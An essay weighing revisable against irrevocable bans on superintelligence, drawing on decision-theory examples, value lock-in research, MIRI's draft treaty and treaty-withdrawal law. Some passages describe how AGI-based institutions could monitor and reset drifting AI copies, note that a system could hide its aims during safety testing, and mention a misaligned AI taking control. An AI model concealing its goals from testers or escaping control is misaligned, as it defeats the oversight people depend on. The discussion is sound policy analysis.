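Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good superintelligence is worth 100, a catastrophe 0, and a future with neither 20. Keeping the question open subtracts 5 from the value of the outcome because of continued research, political conflict and the delay of any benefits. Suppose also that waiting reveals whether superintelligence would be good or catastrophic, and that later people decide correctly.

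| Choice | Value if superintelligence would be good | Value if it would be catastrophic | Expected value at a 10% chance of good | Expected value at an 80% chance of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Irrevocable ban | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Revisable ban | 95 | 15 | 23 | 79 |

If the chance of a good outcome is 10 per cent, someone who could only build now or ban forever would be right to ban forever. A revisable ban is better still. It gives people a future worth 100 in the good case and 20 in the bad one, minus 5 in each, so its expected value is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 15 = 23.

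If building now has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, it scores 80, waiting scores 79 and the irrevocable ban scores 20. Irreversibility raises the standard that building has to meet, but building can meet it. Many people would still refuse a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, because they think catastrophe is far worse relative to the alternatives than these numbers imply or because they reject this way of adding up gains and losses.

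The value of learning the truth is the difference between the value of deciding with knowledge and that of the best choice without it. Before subtracting the loss from waiting, it is 28 − 20 = 8 in the first case and 84 − 80 = 4 in the second. It is highest, at 16, when the chance of a good outcome is 20 per cent, where building now and banning forever are equally good. With these numbers, a revisable ban is the best of the three choices when that chance is between about 6 and 75 per cent.

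These results depend on people learning something while they wait. If they learned nothing, then at a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome they would lose 5 by keeping the question open and still have no good reason to lift the ban, which would leave them with 15. If they did learn, and safety research also raised that chance to 30 per cent, the revisable ban would be worth 39.

### When would an irrevocable ban be better?

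Later people may also make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that they lift the ban if superintelligence would be catastrophic. At a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, the bad case has a probability of 0.9, and lifting the ban in that case reduces the value by 20. The revisable ban is therefore worth 23 − 18*e*, and the irrevocable one is better only if *e* is greater than one in six.

A defender of an irrevocable ban needs that further premise, and it isn't absurd. If one generation wrongly keeps the ban, the next can still lift it, but nobody can correct a wrong repeal once somebody has built superintelligence. Even a small risk of wrong repeal therefore adds up over time. A 2 per cent chance in each decade would become about 18 per cent over a century.

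However, the example ignores the 90 years of ordinary life that would precede a repeal that ends in catastrophe after 90 years. The risk per decade might also fall as people learned more, or if the law made hasty repeal difficult. An irrevocable ban could fail too, because a government might ignore it or a rogue developer might evade it. If it failed in a share *b* of the bad cases, its value would fall to about 20 − 18*b*, setting aside any good superintelligence that somebody built illegally. It would then be better than a revocable ban only if *e* exceeded *b* by more than 1/6, because only the wrong repeals that irrevocability would actually prevent count in its favour.

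The threshold also depends heavily on the chance of a good outcome. If that chance is below about 6 per cent, the irrevocable ban is better even if later people never make a mistake, because such a small chance of a benefit doesn't justify keeping the question open. If it is above 25 per cent, the revisable ban is better even if later people would lift it in every bad case. Between those figures, the answer depends on how much one trusts later people.

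The relevant chance is that people will ever find a way to build a good superintelligence, not that one built next year would turn out well. Someone could put the first chance at 50 per cent and the second at 1. MIRI's leaders seem to hold a view like this, given their hopes for more intelligent researchers. A defender of an irrevocable ban has to be pessimistic about every method people will ever discover, or moderately pessimistic about those methods and quite pessimistic about later people's judgment.

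### Irreversible losses on both sides

Sunstein warns that irreversibility is an ambiguous idea. Every decision is irreversible in some sense: if Jones plays tennis this afternoon, he will never get the afternoon back. More seriously, precautions can cause irreversible losses of their own. A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear power stations, which carry other irreversible risks, and it cannot recover the money it spends on new equipment.

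The American judge Richard Posner defended early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions as buying an option to slow global warming more cheaply later. Sunstein agrees that early action has this value but thinks a full analysis must also count the irreversible costs of the cuts. Fisher, too, found it unclear in the abstract whether uncertainty about the climate was a reason to invest sooner or to wait. The answer depends on how large and how likely the losses are from acting early and from waiting.

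A ban on superintelligence would also cause irreversible losses. Repealing it would not bring back people who died while it was in force, or recover what companies had spent on data centres they were no longer allowed to use. Sunstein accepts that there can be irreversible losses on both sides of a decision, but he thinks those from climate change probably justify the permanent losses involved in preventing them. Losing superintelligence's benefits for some decades is likewise a much smaller loss than losing every later decade. An irrevocable ban would give up the benefits in all those later decades too, so its supporters cannot appeal to this difference in scale nearly as easily.

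Sunstein also describes a second kind of irreversibility, the loss of something unlike anything that might replace it. People who mourn an extinct species don't think of the loss as a sum of money. Human extinction would surely be a loss of this kind, which a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't show. Sunstein doesn't think this settles what to do about such losses, but it is a good reason to treat the numbers in the example only as an illustration.

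### Do temporary bans end?

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that an AI pause meant to be temporary could become indefinite. He pointed to moratoriums that became lasting bans, including those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering, and to regulators so strict that almost nobody built a nuclear power station in the United States for decades. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses Barnett's argument in *Pause For Thought*, a review of a debate about pausing AI.

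The historical record on undoing bans is mixed. Biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research within about a year. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961, two years before the treaty that banned tests above ground. Germany is a better example for Barnett. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, its government shut the oldest reactors, saying the closure would last three months. They never reopened, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, although it had first passed a phase-out law in 2002.

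Barnett's explanation of why an AI pause might last is more persuasive than his examples. If a law requires proof that a superintelligence would be safe, developers may never be able to supply it, because a system could hide its aims during testing. Lifting the ban could also become more dangerous over time, because computer chips would keep improving and developers could suddenly build systems far more powerful than any that people had experience with. A cautious government would see that danger and extend the ban, making the next government's decision harder. MIRI's draft treaty would reduce this problem by limiting both computing power and research into better algorithms, but these limits would make the ban more intrusive.

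In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares repeated delay to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. He thinks that a pause by one leading company would end when a competitor caught up, whereas a tightly enforced worldwide ban would be more likely to last, because nobody would be allowed to continue. The ban that protects people best may therefore also be the hardest to end.

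Most participants in the 2023 debate expected any pause to be temporary, since enforcement would become harder as ordinary computers grew more powerful. Barnett thought a permanent pause would probably require a global police state. Alexander doubted that governments would go that far, but he was not entirely reassured, because people a century ago would not have believed that California could make it so hard to build houses without becoming a police state.

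To include this danger in the example, let *f* be the probability that later people never lift the ban even though superintelligence would be good. At a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, the revisable ban is worth 23 − 18*e* − 8*f*. Even if later people never wrongly lifted it, it would be worse than an irrevocable ban once *f* exceeded three in eight, because people would have borne the burden of keeping open a question that they were unlikely to reopen. At an 80 per cent chance, the formula becomes 79 − 4*e* − 64*f*, so a ban that later people were very unlikely to lift would be a serious mistake. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger for people who are already optimistic about superintelligence.

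As long as later voters can repeal a ban, they are largely responsible if it survives. They would have a stronger complaint against the people of 2026 if the ban survived only because its makers had set a standard of proof that no developer could meet, or had created an enforcement agency too powerful for parliament to control.

### What a long ban could lose

Even if a parliament had the votes to repeal a ban, repeal would not restore the expertise of 2026, because expertise fades when people stop using it. The United States stopped making a secret material for its nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, in 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood it had left. Engineers eventually worked out how to make it again, but it took them years. Lost expertise therefore makes a ban hard, but not impossible, to reverse.

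During a long ban, a country might lose its safety experts as well as its developers, since few students would train for a field with nothing to work on. Lawmakers could prevent some of this loss by funding safety research throughout the ban. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a world in which safety knowledge loses value as AI advances. What researchers learn during an early pause may be partly out of date by the time people need it, so it is not always best to learn first. Postponing the pause also has a drawback, because it delays the extra research.

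Other dangers would continue during a ban. In 2023, Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 per cent, but he thought it more likely than not that, without AI, humanity would die out or decline badly within a century. He considered engineered diseases the most likely cause. His figures are guesses. AI that falls short of superintelligence might also help people make vaccines. He also thought that short, well-designed pauses could do a lot of good.

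In the example, the value of 20 for a future without superintelligence already allows for such dangers, but a disaster could also strike before people lifted a revisable ban. There might be a 10 per cent chance that a disaster would destroy a future that superintelligence would have made good. The revisable ban would then be worth 22 instead of 23 if superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of turning out well, and 71 instead of 79 if it had an 80 per cent chance. Waiting is therefore riskier for people who already have good reason to expect success.

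Later people might also learn that their future without superintelligence was worse than anyone had thought. If its value fell from 20 to 5, building superintelligence would become the better choice even with a 10 per cent chance of success, because the gamble would be worth 10. They could decide whether to take that gamble under a revisable ban, but an irrevocable ban would leave them with 5.

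## Would a permanent ban impose one generation's values for good?

The people of 2150 may disagree with the people of 2026 about values as well as facts. They might accept more risk to cure disease, or think that digital minds deserve a chance to exist. An irrevocable ban would settle these questions by the standards of 2026. Some philosophers worry about this kind of value lock-in, in which one set of values or rules becomes very hard to displace for a very long time.

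The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill warns against fixing one generation's values permanently in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Almost every generation has held some values that later people found abominable, and most people didn't notice at the time. Romans could think themselves more civilised than their neighbours while beating their slaves. If Europeans had been able to fix their morality permanently in the eighteenth century, slavery might still be legal and women might still be unable to vote. The present generation is very unlikely to be the first to have got everything right. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that although he is a moral philosopher he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. That uncertainty is a reason to avoid both rushing to build such a society and forbidding it for ever.

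A ban on one technology locks in much less than a moral code does, though. If France had irrevocably banned flight in 1783, when the Montgolfier brothers launched their first balloon, the French would have no aeroplanes, but they could still have abolished slavery and given women the vote. A superintelligence ban would mainly lock in the judgment that no possible benefit could justify the risk. How much that would limit later generations depends on how large a part superintelligence would have played in their future.

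### Can a chosen future be a catastrophe?

Bostrom counts any drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists permanent stagnation alongside extinction. Humanity stagnates in his sense if it survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. Even a comfortable million years on Earth might be a tiny fraction of what people could have had. A world that never built a superintelligence would probably never reach technological maturity, so a permanent ban might lead to this kind of catastrophe. In 2002 Bostrom had already given the example of a world government that halted technological progress and used surveillance to prevent rebellion.

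In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) similarly counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, describing it as a world "with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". According to an article on the EA Forum, a discussion site, he distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants, that some people impose on the rest, and that most people want. His examples of the last kind include worlds that renounce all further technological progress and so can't protect themselves from natural disasters. On his view, a ban could be a catastrophe even if almost everyone had voted for it and their descendants were content. A superintelligence ban is narrower than his example, because people could still learn to deflect asteroids.

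An irrevocable ban could also become a dystopia that nobody wants. The EA Forum article repeats Scott Alexander's example of a society where everyone hates the rule that they must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, but obeys it because everyone else would unite to kill anyone who stopped. Likewise, everyone in 2150 might want to lift the ban, yet each official might keep enforcing it for fear of what the others would do to anyone who refused.

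Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the meaning of "existential catastrophe" unclear and discusses whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. A ban that Parliament could repeal on any day would leave humanity's potential intact, even if everybody were sure that Parliament would never repeal it. Measured by expected value, however, that ban would be about as bad as an irrevocable one.

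Many people would reject this way of judging the future. *Democratising Risk* criticises the most popular definitions of existential risk as techno-utopian. The EA Forum article concedes that what counts as a dystopia depends on one's moral theory. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, could count a future as dystopian even if everyone always lived as well as the most privileged people in rich countries do today, because so much more happiness was possible. Anyone who would be delighted to leave their grandchildren such a world has good reason to doubt the definition.

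In *Why can't we accept the human condition*, another forum user, H.F., asked what would be wrong with humans remaining the dominant species for more than 10,000 years and never building machines as capable as themselves. H.F. later no longer thought it realistic to halt technological progress permanently, but that doubt wasn't about whether such a world would be good.

The future could also be open under a permanent ban. People could still change their governments, religions and families, and might settle other planets. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say society doesn't have to choose between accepting the risks of AI and fading out on a single planet. They think other routes lead to a future just as bright. However, these routes may still take people beyond present human intelligence.

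The argument that people could have a good future without superintelligence is a fair response to the claim that a permanent ban would be a catastrophe, but it is less convincing as a response to someone in 2150 who agrees that life is good and still wants to decide about superintelligence for herself.

### How advanced AI could fix values

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, and they have failed. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted 12 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would remove the usual causes of failure. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They think an institution built on AGI could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

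Such an institution would have to preserve exactly what its founders wanted. Written documents do this poorly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new dilemma. Founders with AGI could store a digital mind that understood their aims and run it whenever a hard case arose. They would keep many copies in different places and correct errors by majority vote. The chance that random damage corrupts most of the copies falls exponentially as the number of copies grows.

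The institution would also need loyal staff. Human officials have their own desires, and successors with different ideas eventually replace them. AGI systems could do every essential job instead. They might drift from their original goals as they learned, so the institution would reset them often and have less experienced copies supervise them. For the most important decisions, it could start several fresh copies, give each the evidence in a different order and compare their answers. If an argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could keep them away from it, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

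This assumes that somebody can make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Nobody knows how to do that reliably yet, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The systems would not have to exceed human ability or compete with less obedient AI, which a dominant institution could ban.

Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. The argument assumes that it starts with uncontested military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. It could survive a local disaster by keeping copies elsewhere, and an asteroid's dust cloud by running on nuclear power. It could also assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, eight chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and the price of computing has fallen for decades. The institution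 might not need to watch everyone if it could stop people from building rival weapons or escaping into space. Alien civilizations are the main threat it could not plan for.

*AGI and Lock-in* addresses what would be possible, not what is likely, and acknowledges that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goal they could not later change. It expresses less certainty that AI systems would stay loyal to such a goal than that the goal could be stored. Leaving aside alien civilizations, it rates stability for a trillion years as more likely than not to be possible, though it claims robust support only for a probability of at least 20 per cent. It expresses particular confidence about millions of years on Earth, and even a few centuries of stability would matter for a superintelligence ban.

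### Would a ban kept by people last?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define value lock-in as occurring when powerful people or machines become very unlikely to adopt any values outside a much smaller set than before. This definition depends on what is likely to happen, not on what the law permits, so an unamendable clause that judges will probably set aside in fifty years locks in very little. Honduras's ban on presidential re-election, for example, lasted 33 years before judges set it aside.

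A superintelligence ban would have to withstand new technology as well as new judges. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability to a third every year. If this continued for ten years, a system that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take fewer than 2 × 10²¹, which is below the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²². The treaty's limits on research are meant to slow this progress, but MIRI's leaders doubt that anyone can stop it completely.

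A ban would forbid most of the tools that could make a rule last for a very long time. Officials enforcing an irrevocable ban by ordinary means would grow old, disagree about what it meant and miss some violations, while a government with advanced AI could fix its own values far more firmly. Anyone who fears value lock-in therefore has a good reason to support a ban, at least until people know how to prevent the technology from being used this way.

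How strongly the risk of lock-in supports a ban depends on how the ban defines superintelligence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think human-level AI would be enough for lock-in, and perhaps even AI well below human level in some areas. The Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence as machines better than all humans at most tasks, so a ban that used its definition would still allow AI at or below human level. Sanders and Casar's bill would do more to prevent lock-in because it covers systems that match human performance.

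MacAskill's later work mostly supports the comparison. His *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes a government that uses an AGI to enforce a constitution. Officials could restart the original AGI to check that its successors had stayed faithful, as if Americans could consult Madison and Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court. MacAskill also thinks death naturally limits how long values stay fixed. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who could design the next generation's preferences might not need much force, because his subjects would approve of him.

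It is hard to tell how much the deaths of rulers have kept their values from lasting. *AGI and Lock-in* summarises the work of the American economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the paper also reports an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, loyal AI soldiers and police would do more to keep a dictator in power than a longer life would.

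Counting on a ban to weaken over time is risky because of what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity." A world government that can secure its power for ten years might use that time to develop the means of staying for another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. It could eventually make its rule permanent, even if it began without the technology to do so. The agency that enforced a superintelligence ban might do the same if it kept the best AI for itself.

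Values can also last without such technology. MacAskill estimates that some of the liberal ideas of the US Constitution's framers have survived for over 250 years. He thinks these ideas could last far longer if the United States built superintelligence first and had AGI enforce institutions based on them. A temporary ban would therefore delay the danger of lock-in without removing it. A later generation's values would be in force when the danger arrived, and nobody can be sure that those values would be better.

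In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a paradox: people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. An irrevocable ban could be such an institution, but only if every superintelligence would permanently settle more questions than the ban does. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an AI-based institution could instead leave the results of democratic votes or moral reflection open and be stable in everything else. If people could build that, they would need the ban less, but an irrevocable ban would stop them from trying.

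### Could the enforcement outlast its purpose?

Even if a ban left later generations free to choose most of their values, the powers needed to enforce it might not. Bostrom presents the general problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default devastates the civilization that makes it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials. Governments could not have relied on deterrence, because among millions of people somebody would have wanted to use one.

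Bostrom argues that if the urn contains a black ball, people could survive drawing it only with far more effective policing and global government than they have now. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts human monitors to suspicious behaviour. He does not recommend building this today, and he warns that it could keep a tyranny in power. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treats his argument as a serious challenge to people who expect political liberty and technological progress to go together. The good record of past technology does little to rebut his argument. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that technology's benefits have far exceeded its everyday risks, but that people have not had enough generations of progress to know how bad the rare disasters could be.

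Superintelligence may be a black ball, but nobody can currently build it at home. Training the most capable systems takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors can watch data centres and leave most people alone. Under MIRI's draft treaty, anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty's governing council might be able to switch chips off remotely. Governments would interview researchers who had worked on banned topics, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Teaching or publishing the banned research would be illegal.

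The draft acknowledges that governments could misuse some of these powers for authoritarian ends, and that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". It defends the powers on two grounds. Without a treaty, a private company might build a superintelligence that it could control, leaving perhaps one to ten people with unrivalled power. And without limits on research, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Monitoring them all would be morally undesirable even if it worked, so the drafters prefer to restrict a few thousand specialists.

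That trade-off is reasonable for some decades, but it gets worse with time. The draft estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while up to tens of millions of people have some basic knowledge of AI. If any of them eventually found a cheap way to build superintelligence, the government would have to give up the ban or monitor far more people, and an irrevocable ban would rule out the first option.

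Caplan has warned that protecting against one disaster could cause another. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), he argued that totalitarian states tend to soften when their leaders die and when their people can see richer and happier societies abroad. Under a world government, there would be no societies abroad for people to see. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He would lower this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25 per cent if only one remained.

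These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a ban would be much safer under many independent states than under a single world authority. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says major powers might agree to stronger global governance to prevent an AI race, and that a global government's constitution could then last an extremely long time. MIRI's draft keeps states independent, though it gives the United States and China most of the power over the treaty.

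Some past controls on dangerous knowledge have lasted much longer than others. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which MIRI cites as a precedent, made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and that rule is still in force after eighty years. Nuclear weapons are still dangerous, so this does not show that the secrecy has outlived its purpose. The American government also treated cryptography as a weapon until 1996, by which time banks and internet companies needed it. Other controls ended more promptly. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspections for 13 years, and they stopped in 2001. In 1994, about two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Western allies dissolved CoCom, which had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc.

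The missile inspections had a fixed term, and CoCom lost its enemy. An irrevocable ban would have no fixed term, and its enforcers could always say that somebody might still build superintelligence. They would also have powerful tools, because MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing AI, which can already read messages and analyse video on a scale no secret police force could manage with human staff. Even if the ban prevented superintelligence, it could leave officials with more power over the public than before.

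### Comparing the two kinds of lock-in

The table compares an irrevocable ban with values that someone makes permanent using advanced AI. It also includes a combination of the two, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an AGI could preserve goals such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

| | Irrevocable ban kept by people | Values fixed by advanced AI | Ban enforced by advanced AI |
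|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One technology, and the research and computing that officials restrict to prevent it | Potentially all of politics and morality | One technology, and whatever else the AI must control to prevent it |
| Reversibility | No lawful exit, but people can disobey, evade or overthrow it | Possibly none for millions of years | Possibly none for millions of years |
| Who controls it | Judges and officials, whom others eventually replace | Whoever set the AI's goals, or the AI itself if it is misaligned | Whoever wrote the ban into the AI's goals |

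A ban enforced by people is the least dangerous of the three, by a wide margin if its enforcers stay answerable to voters. But the comparison covers only a superintelligence that somebody uses to lock in values or one that takes control. If a superintelligence's owners left elected governments in charge and those governments could switch it off, later people would have more freedom than under an irrevocable ban.

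The fact that a permanent ban will probably fail does not make it legitimate. A legislature that repeals a law gives the choice back to the public, but a rogue developer who evades an irrevocable ban makes the choice for everyone, and might build a system that fixes values for good. Later voters would have had no say in keeping or ending the ban.

A government that wanted its ban to be permanent might be tempted to have AI enforce it, since that would keep the ban from weakening over time. But the government would then have to build something close to the superintelligence it had banned, and be certain that nobody would ever need to change the AI's instructions.

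## Can a treaty bind states for ever?

A British ban would not stop a company in another country from building a superintelligence, so ControlAI also wants a worldwide treaty. If Parliament repealed the ban in 2060 while the treaty was still in force, British engineers could build a superintelligence without committing a crime at home, but Britain would be breaking its promise to every other member of the treaty.

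Jefferson thought that no generation could make law for the next, but he was less radical about treaties. In 1793, as secretary of state, he advised George Washington that America's treaties with France had survived the French Revolution because the two nations that made them still existed. He added that a nation need not keep a treaty if doing so would destroy the nation. Many modern arms treaties contain a similar exception, and they usually let the state that wants to leave decide whether the exception applies.

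### What the law of treaties allows

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the main rules on leaving a treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. The parties can therefore end any treaty together, even one they declared eternal. But nearly 200 governments seldom all agree, so in practice it matters more whether one state can leave without the others' consent.

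Many treaties with no end date allow states to withdraw. The Chemical Weapons Convention is of "unlimited duration", but a party may leave on 90 days' notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was also unlimited, and the United States left it in 2002 to build defences against missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. "Unlimited duration" means only that a treaty does not expire by itself, and "permanent" has a similar meaning in reports about the American bill.

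Under Article 56, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that does not mention withdrawal unless it shows that the parties meant to allow it or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The state must then give at least 12 months' notice. If diplomats copied ControlAI's list of treaty terms without adding an exit clause, they might, perhaps unintentionally, create a ban that no state could leave on its own.

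If researchers found a safe way to build a superintelligence in 2060, a government might hope to leave such a treaty because circumstances had changed. Article 62 lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. The danger of superintelligence would surely have been an essential basis of their consent. But governments could hardly call safe methods unforeseen when many of the ban's supporters hope for them, and the parties would still have the same obligation not to build a superintelligence.

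The International Court of Justice has read the rule narrowly. Hungary tried to abandon a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on damming the Danube, arguing in part that people had since learned more about the environmental damage. The court rejected the argument in 1997, partly because it found that such advances in knowledge were not completely unforeseen. Later governments therefore should not rely on Article 62 to end a ban that science has made unnecessary. The drafters would have to include a way to end the ban in the treaty itself.

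States are more likely to get out of the treaty because another state cheats. Under Article 60, if one party commits a serious breach that radically changes every other party's position, each of the others may suspend the treaty for itself. A secret superintelligence project would almost certainly qualify. The rule is fair to states that have kept their word, but here it could be disastrous, because one government's cheating would leave all the others legally free to race to build superintelligence. The treaty could replace this rule with its own procedure for responding to breaches.

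### Exit terms in existing treaties

The table compares the terms on which a single state can leave some existing treaties.

| Treaty | Duration | When one state may leave | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first, indefinite since 1995 | When it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Unlimited | As above | 90 days |
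| Landmine treaty (1997) | Unlimited | For any reason that it explains, but not during an armed conflict | 6 months |
| Antarctic environmental protocol (1991) | No end date | If an agreed change to the mining ban has not taken effect within three years | 2 years |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | No end date | No provision | None |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, began with something close to Jefferson's expiry date. It required a conference after 25 years to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote. Each state kept its right to withdraw, but the parties gave up their power to let the treaty lapse. Many states without nuclear weapons have since complained that the nuclear powers are disarming too slowly, and they can no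 longer threaten to refuse renewal. If a superintelligence treaty had a single renewal date, the governments in office on that date could likewise make it permanent, deciding for all later governments.

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed it needed to wait only one more day. It blamed American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite the sanctions that the United Nations Security Council then imposed. The legal dispute about whether it had left the treaty made little difference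 to anyone's safety.

The protocol that bans mining in Antarctica is a better model for a ban meant to last. The ban has no expiry date, though people often say it expires in 2048. Until then, changing it requires the agreement of all the consultative parties, the states with a vote in Antarctic affairs. From 2048, any of them can call a conference, which can adopt a change by a majority of all the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties, including all 26 of those states, must then ratify the change. The mining ban also continues unless a binding system for regulating mining is in force. If a change adopted by the conference has not taken effect within three years, any party may withdraw.

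The Antarctic protocol's ban on mining does not expire on a set date, and no government can mine until rules for mining have been agreed. Any of the original 26 states can still block a change, but if one does, the others may leave. The United States insisted on this right to leave because it did not want a single state to be able to keep the ban in force for ever. Such a right would be harder to accept in a ban on superintelligence, because a government that left might endanger everyone rather than spoil a coastline.

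Some treaties probably allow no unilateral exit. In August 1997 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, replied in October that international law did not permit this. It noted that a protocol adopted with the covenant has an exit clause, so the drafters had not left one out of the covenant by oversight. It also argued that the covenant's rights belong to the people living in a country, who keep them when the government changes.

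Supporters of a superintelligence ban could argue that it, too, protects people rather than governments, so no government may give the protection away. That is a good argument against letting a president withdraw on a whim. But the covenant protects people in 2150 from their own rulers and leaves them free to decide how to use their rights. A ban with no exit would also restrict what they could decide together.

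### The landmine withdrawals

Until 2025, the landmine treaty seemed secure in Europe, where every member of the European Union belonged to it. That year, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

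The governments said that Russia, which had never joined the treaty, had made the region more dangerous. In the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025), the ministers said they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". In its notice, which the United Nations circulated as *Poland* (2025), Poland complained that enemies could exploit the "military asymmetry" created by its restraint.

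These withdrawals show an exit right working as its defenders intend. Poland had ratified the treaty only in 2012, and when later leaders faced a new threat, they reconsidered, gave their reasons publicly and waited six months. The other parties expressed regret but could not stop them. A government that feared a rival's secret superintelligence project could make almost the same complaint about asymmetry, and its departure would give another government a reason to leave.

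Ukraine was already at war, so it could not withdraw until the fighting ended. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Abramson reports that the other parties rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension. Like Ulysses's ropes, the wartime rule holds a state to its promise when the temptation to break it is strongest. Poland and Finland avoided the rule by leaving while they were at peace. If a superintelligence treaty similarly barred withdrawal once a race had begun, nervous governments would have a reason to leave as soon as they heard rumours of one.

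### Rules that no treaty can override

International law does have some rules that states cannot opt out of, even by treaty. These are called peremptory norms, or *jus cogens*. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm that exists when the treaty is made (Article 53), and it becomes void if a conflicting norm emerges later (Article 64).

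In its *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022), the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explains how to recognise such norms. The norm must be a rule of general international law, which usually begins as custom, meaning a general practice that states accept as legally required. A "very large and representative majority" of states must also accept that nobody may depart from it. Government statements, national laws and court decisions can be evidence of that acceptance. The views of scientists and campaigners can provide context, but a petition cannot create a peremptory norm, however many people sign it.

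The Commission lists eight norms that it had previously recognised, without claiming the list is complete. Six prohibit aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid. The other two are the right of self-determination and the basic rules of humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. These norms bind every state, even one that has always objected to them.

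Even peremptory norms can legally be changed. Both the convention and the International Law Commission define them as norms that a later norm of the same rank can modify. Such a change would be hard to make, because a treaty that permitted the forbidden conduct would be void, and an ordinary custom that conflicted with the norm could not arise. Nearly all states would have to change their minds more or less together. If they did, they would no longer be bound by their predecessors' judgment under international law, as they would be under an irrevocable ban.

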